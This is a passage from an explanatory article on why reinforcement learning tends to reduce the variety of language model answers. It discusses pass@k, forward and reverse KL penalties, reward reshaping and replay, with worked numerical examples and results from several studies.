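Part of the lost variety was worthless because it consisted of different wrong answers. To exclude this part, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among correct answers only. In tasks with precise formatting instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it was a real narrowing. In mathematics, 57% to 64% remained. In one set of programming problems, less than 10% remained, although another measure showed that the correct programs had also become more alike in structure.

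Users want the same correct answer every time they ask an arithmetic question or look up the dose of a medicine, but they may want variety in stories. Think and Instruct lost about 63% of their variety in stories, while a language model acting as judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The judge compared individual stories, so it could not penalise a model for producing much the same story for every user. On questions about contested values, Think lost 78% of its variety, but the measure doesn't show whether any opinions disappeared or which ones.

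### Success over many attempts

Variety also matters for hard problems when someone can check the answers, because a model then needs only one correct answer among many attempts. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while another always solves the same 60% of problems and never solves the rest. The second model does better on a single attempt, but with 16 attempts the first solves almost every problem and the second still solves 60%.

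Pass@*k* is the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) describes a common pattern in which reinforcement learning raises pass@1 but lowers pass@*k*. Karouzos and colleagues found something similar when they compared two trained versions of a model, Think and Instruct, on programming problems. With one attempt, Think solved 87.7% of the problems and Instruct solved 81.2%, but with 16 attempts, Instruct solved 98.2% and Think solved 95.7%.

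Another way to use many attempts is to take the most common answer. In primary-school mathematics, this raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points but Think's by only 0.4, partly because Think was already right 93% of the time. On questions designed to test common misconceptions, it made every model less accurate, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

Some researchers have concluded from such results that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. On this view, as *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) summarises it, the starting model limits what training can reinforce. The mathematics results fit this view, since the base, RL-Zero and fully trained models all solved 94% to 97% of problems within 16 attempts.

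The bound still allows large improvements. Suppose the starting model finds a correct proof once in 10,000 attempts, so 16 attempts have a 0.16% chance of success. With a reward of 1 for a correct proof, 0 for anything else and a *β* of 0.1, the penalised optimum gives the correct proof a probability of 69%, which is a new ability for anyone using the model. Training has to find the proof at least once before it can reinforce it, so longer runs with more attempts can widen what a model does in practice, but they can also narrow it. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that variety on planning tasks kept declining during training without a KL penalty. A comparison at 16 attempts can't show which effect is larger on harder problems.

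### Rewarding variety

Developers can change an objective that specifies a narrow target. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good answers that the starting model rarely gives, just enough to make all good answers equally likely at the optimum. If the starting model gives two equally rewarded answers 60% and 40% of the time, and *β* is 0.1, the less common answer needs an extra reward of 0.1 × log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.04. They report more variety with no loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

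*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes inverse probability scaling, which divides each reward by the answer's current probability and so favours answers the model rarely produces. Each answer's share of the output then settles in proportion to its reward. The river and thief metaphors, with rewards of 1.0 and 1.1, would get 48% and 52%, so a small error in the reward would no longer make one displace the other.

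Other remedies change how training measures the distance between the model's distribution and the target distribution. The KL divergence depends on which of the two supplies the answers being averaged. Reverse KL averages over the model's answers, so it mainly penalises answers that the target makes unlikely. Forward KL averages over the target's answers, so it mainly penalises the model for omitting some of them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that supervised training minimises forward KL and penalised reinforcement learning minimises reverse KL.

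The direction of the KL divergence matters only when the model can't match the target exactly. Suppose the target splits almost evenly between two correct answers and gives a wrong one a probability of 0.1%. A limited model can either give one correct answer 98% of the time and each of the other two answers 1% of the time, or give all three equally often. Reverse KL is 0.64 for the first option and 1.67 for the second, so minimising it selects the first. Forward KL is 1.61 and 0.40, so minimising it selects the second, even though a third of the answers would then be wrong. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this effect of reverse KL on limited models as a cause of collapse when the reward depends only on whether an answer is right or wrong.

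*The Choice of Divergence* replaces the usual penalty with forward KL from the starting model, which keeps training the model on its original range of answers. In the paper's experiments, this produced several styles of solution, while reverse KL produced one. GX-Chen and colleagues warn that adding a forward-KL penalty to a reward doesn't guarantee coverage, because the reward also shapes the target. Making forward KL the whole objective would avoid this, but *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) notes that it requires samples from the target, which are hard to get. That paper instead adds a penalty on the mean squared error between the model's probabilities and the target's. Squared error is suitable here because it is applied to probabilities, so leaving out an answer raises the error.

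*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compared the ordinary KL penalty with replay, in which the model trains again on correct solutions it found earlier. The table shows results for a small model with the strongest penalty tested.

| Task | Method | Variety score | Solved within 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | KL penalty | 0.93 | 83% |
| PantryPlan | Replay | 0.56 | 80% |
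| MathIR | KL penalty | 0.10 | 21% |
| MathIR | Replay | 0.04 | 82% |

The penalty worked well on PantryPlan, where the starting model already had a variety score of 0.91. On MathIR it kept more variety than replay did but prevented the model from learning most of the task. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* similarly concludes that a penalty helps when the starting model is reasonably capable and can limit how much a weak one improves.

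Developers can also act before or after reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues recommend taking example answers from more than two models. They found that stopping Think from writing out its reasoning did not restore variety, and concluded that changes at the time of use are not enough. Schaeffer and colleagues, however, found that rewording the request helps. Asking the model to write as a poet and use startling imagery reduced the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, so some of the measured gain may be in wording.

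### How far the parallel with squared error goes

Like MSE, average reward combines scores for individual outputs without comparing the outputs with one another. A model that produces the same story for every user can therefore score well, and a more powerful optimiser would not correct this.

Squared error and reward training reduce variety in different ways. Squared error pulls predictions towards the average of the possible outputs, such as the grey smudge between a 3 and an 8. Reward training makes a model favour one high-reward output, so a model choosing between a river and a thief as a metaphor picks one of them rather than blending the two.

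For squared error, the law of total variance determines how much variance the best predictions lose. The penalised optimum can also be derived exactly, but it may keep nearly all of the starting model's variety or almost none, depending on that model, the reward gaps and *β*. Trained models may also be far from the optimum. This is why Kirk and colleagues could find less variety with a stronger penalty, and why reinforcement learning could slightly increase variety in Think.

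The right amount of variety is also harder to define for language models than for missing data. An analyst who fills in missing heights can compare the results with the heights of real people. Researchers have no reliable collection of human answers to a request such as "write a metaphor about time", and users might not want a model's answers to vary exactly as people's do.
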